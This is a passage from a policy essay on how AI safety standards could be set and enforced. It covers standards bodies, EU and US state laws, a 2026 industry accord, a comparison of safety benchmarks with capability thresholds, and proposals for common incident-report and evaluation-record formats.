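But an early standard can also write a bad test into law. A commenter on the essay, who had written a report on AI standards, added that standards rarely influence the leading companies and are better for spreading those companies' methods to everyone else. If so, a standard may do little about the newest and most dangerous model, because only the people who built it understand it well enough to write the standard.

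The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both want faster bodies to do the technical work. Someone has to start early, as O'Keefe and colleagues argue, but Roberts and Ziosi are right that ISO is the wrong place to decide how to test next year's model. A reasonable compromise is for consortia to publish drafts with an expiry date, and for formal bodies to adopt only the parts that still hold after several generations of models. Roberts and Ziosi's evidence is weaker for this purpose because they studied fairness, which countries disagree about much more than they do about nerve agents. One interviewee noted that an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. The Frontier Model Forum thinks countries may find it easier to agree on extreme risks, but even countries that agree something is dangerous would still have to decide how much of the danger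 to accept.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards (2024)* suggests choosing which countries work on a standard according to its subject. Like-minded governments could agree on thresholds fairly quickly. The United States and China could work on standards that build trust between them and set a minimum level of safety, such as plans for responding to incidents. Including all countries would make a standard more legitimate but slower to write.

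### Can laws and promises supply the incentive?

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards that mainly protect third parties.

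The law doesn't contain a threshold, however. Under the code of practice that accompanies it, developers define their own levels of risk and explain why they consider them acceptable. The Commission can object, but it has no agreed figure to cite. California's law, in force since January 2026, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and explain how they have taken account of existing standards. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said at the February discussion that American states were leaving much of the content of these policies to the standards process.

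A developer can obey a rule that it must have a policy by writing an undemanding one. The same danger arose when the Defense Department ordered computers with TPMs. Responding to a similar worry, Barnhart said regulators would reject a standard that was too abstract or reflected only the lowest common denominator. That is plausible for the Commission, which has experts and can impose fines, but less plausible for a state government with a handful of specialists.

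Illinois has a law on audits, but without a common standard, an auditor can judge only whether a developer follows its policy, not whether the policy is strict enough. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that an independent body accredit those who certify AI systems, because otherwise companies may look for the most lenient certifier, as they did under the Common Criteria.

A voluntary promise is weaker still. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and says the accord is not legally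 enforceable. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that five days after the signing Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

Publicity could give such an accord some force. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls three times a year. Of 98 countries it had listed, 72 had improved enough to be removed. Narayanan and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Clayton's office could begin by publishing which companies had let in an auditor and what they had refused to show. Publicity would put less pressure on AI companies, though, because banks treat customers from a listed country with more suspicion, while an AI company would face no comparable penalty unless buyers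 or governments imposed one.

The verdicts for the two kinds of safety standard are as follows.

| Condition for success | Shared safety benchmark | Shared capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow problem that a machine can check, with a benefit for the first adopter | **Partly.** A machine can grade answers, though with errors, and a good grade may attract customers | **No.** Nobody can calculate an acceptable risk, and a developer that pauses alone loses business |
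| An accepted process, usable patents and little legal risk | **Mostly.** Anyone can join the working group, and a common test carries little legal risk | **Partly.** Members agree on the dangers, but outsiders have little say and a joint promise to delay models could break competition law |
| A test of the right property, cheap enough to repeat | **Partly.** It is cheap, but says little about rare failures or determined attackers | **No.** Testers can measure some capabilities but not the chance of a catastrophe |
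| A reason to accept checks, and someone to maintain the reference values | **Partly.** MLCommons maintains the prompts and the judges, but developers need not take part | **Not yet.** Developers set their own thresholds and largely judge themselves |
| A few actors who can make it the default, or a body that can require its use | **Not yet.** A regulator or large buyers could require a grade | **Partly.** The EU can punish careless developers but has no common threshold to enforce |
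| Updates faster than the threats, and someone to retire old versions | **Partly.** MLCommons declares old versions obsolete, but its jailbreak test is behind schedule | **Partly.** Developers can revise their policies quickly, which also lets them weaken them quickly |

### What could be standardised now

Some useful standards do not require anyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk. In 2024 NIST listed several subjects as urgent and ready for standards, including terminology, testing practice and incident response plans. It thought others, such as methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers, needed more research first.

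Incident reports are a good place to start. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU has separate requirements. A common form could record the model version, what happened, who was harmed, how the developer found out and what it changed. A computer could check that the form was complete. The first developer to use the form would save work even if no others adopted it, because it could send the same facts to each regulator.

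The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include a May 2026 brief on incident reporting, so its members have some material to build on. The law will not cover every near miss, and companies are reluctant to publicise their own. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that professional organisations collect anonymous reports and share summaries with the industry and governments. They also recommend protecting employees who report that a company has broken a standard.

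Records of evaluations need a common format just as much. Suppose two laboratories test whether the same model can be made to give dangerous answers. One makes a single attempt with each prompt and reports a failure rate of 2 per cent. The other makes ten attempts with each prompt, counts a failure if any of them produces a dangerous answer, and reports 18 per cent. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of producing a dangerous answer, the results agree, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ is about 18 per cent. Readers can see this only if the record gives the number of attempts. It should also give the system prompt, the safeguards in place, the error rate of whoever judged the answers, and who paid for the test.

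Common terms would prevent a similar confusion over thresholds. Britain's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The definition used by FEMA, the American emergency agency, requires "extraordinary levels" of casualties or disruption, without giving a number. AI developers have no common figure, so two companies can both promise to prevent catastrophes but mean very different levels of harm.

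These records would let outsiders check whether the more ambitious standards work, though none of them would stop a dangerous answer. For example, if chatbots graded Very Good caused as many incidents per million uses as those graded Fair, MLCommons would know it was measuring the wrong thing.
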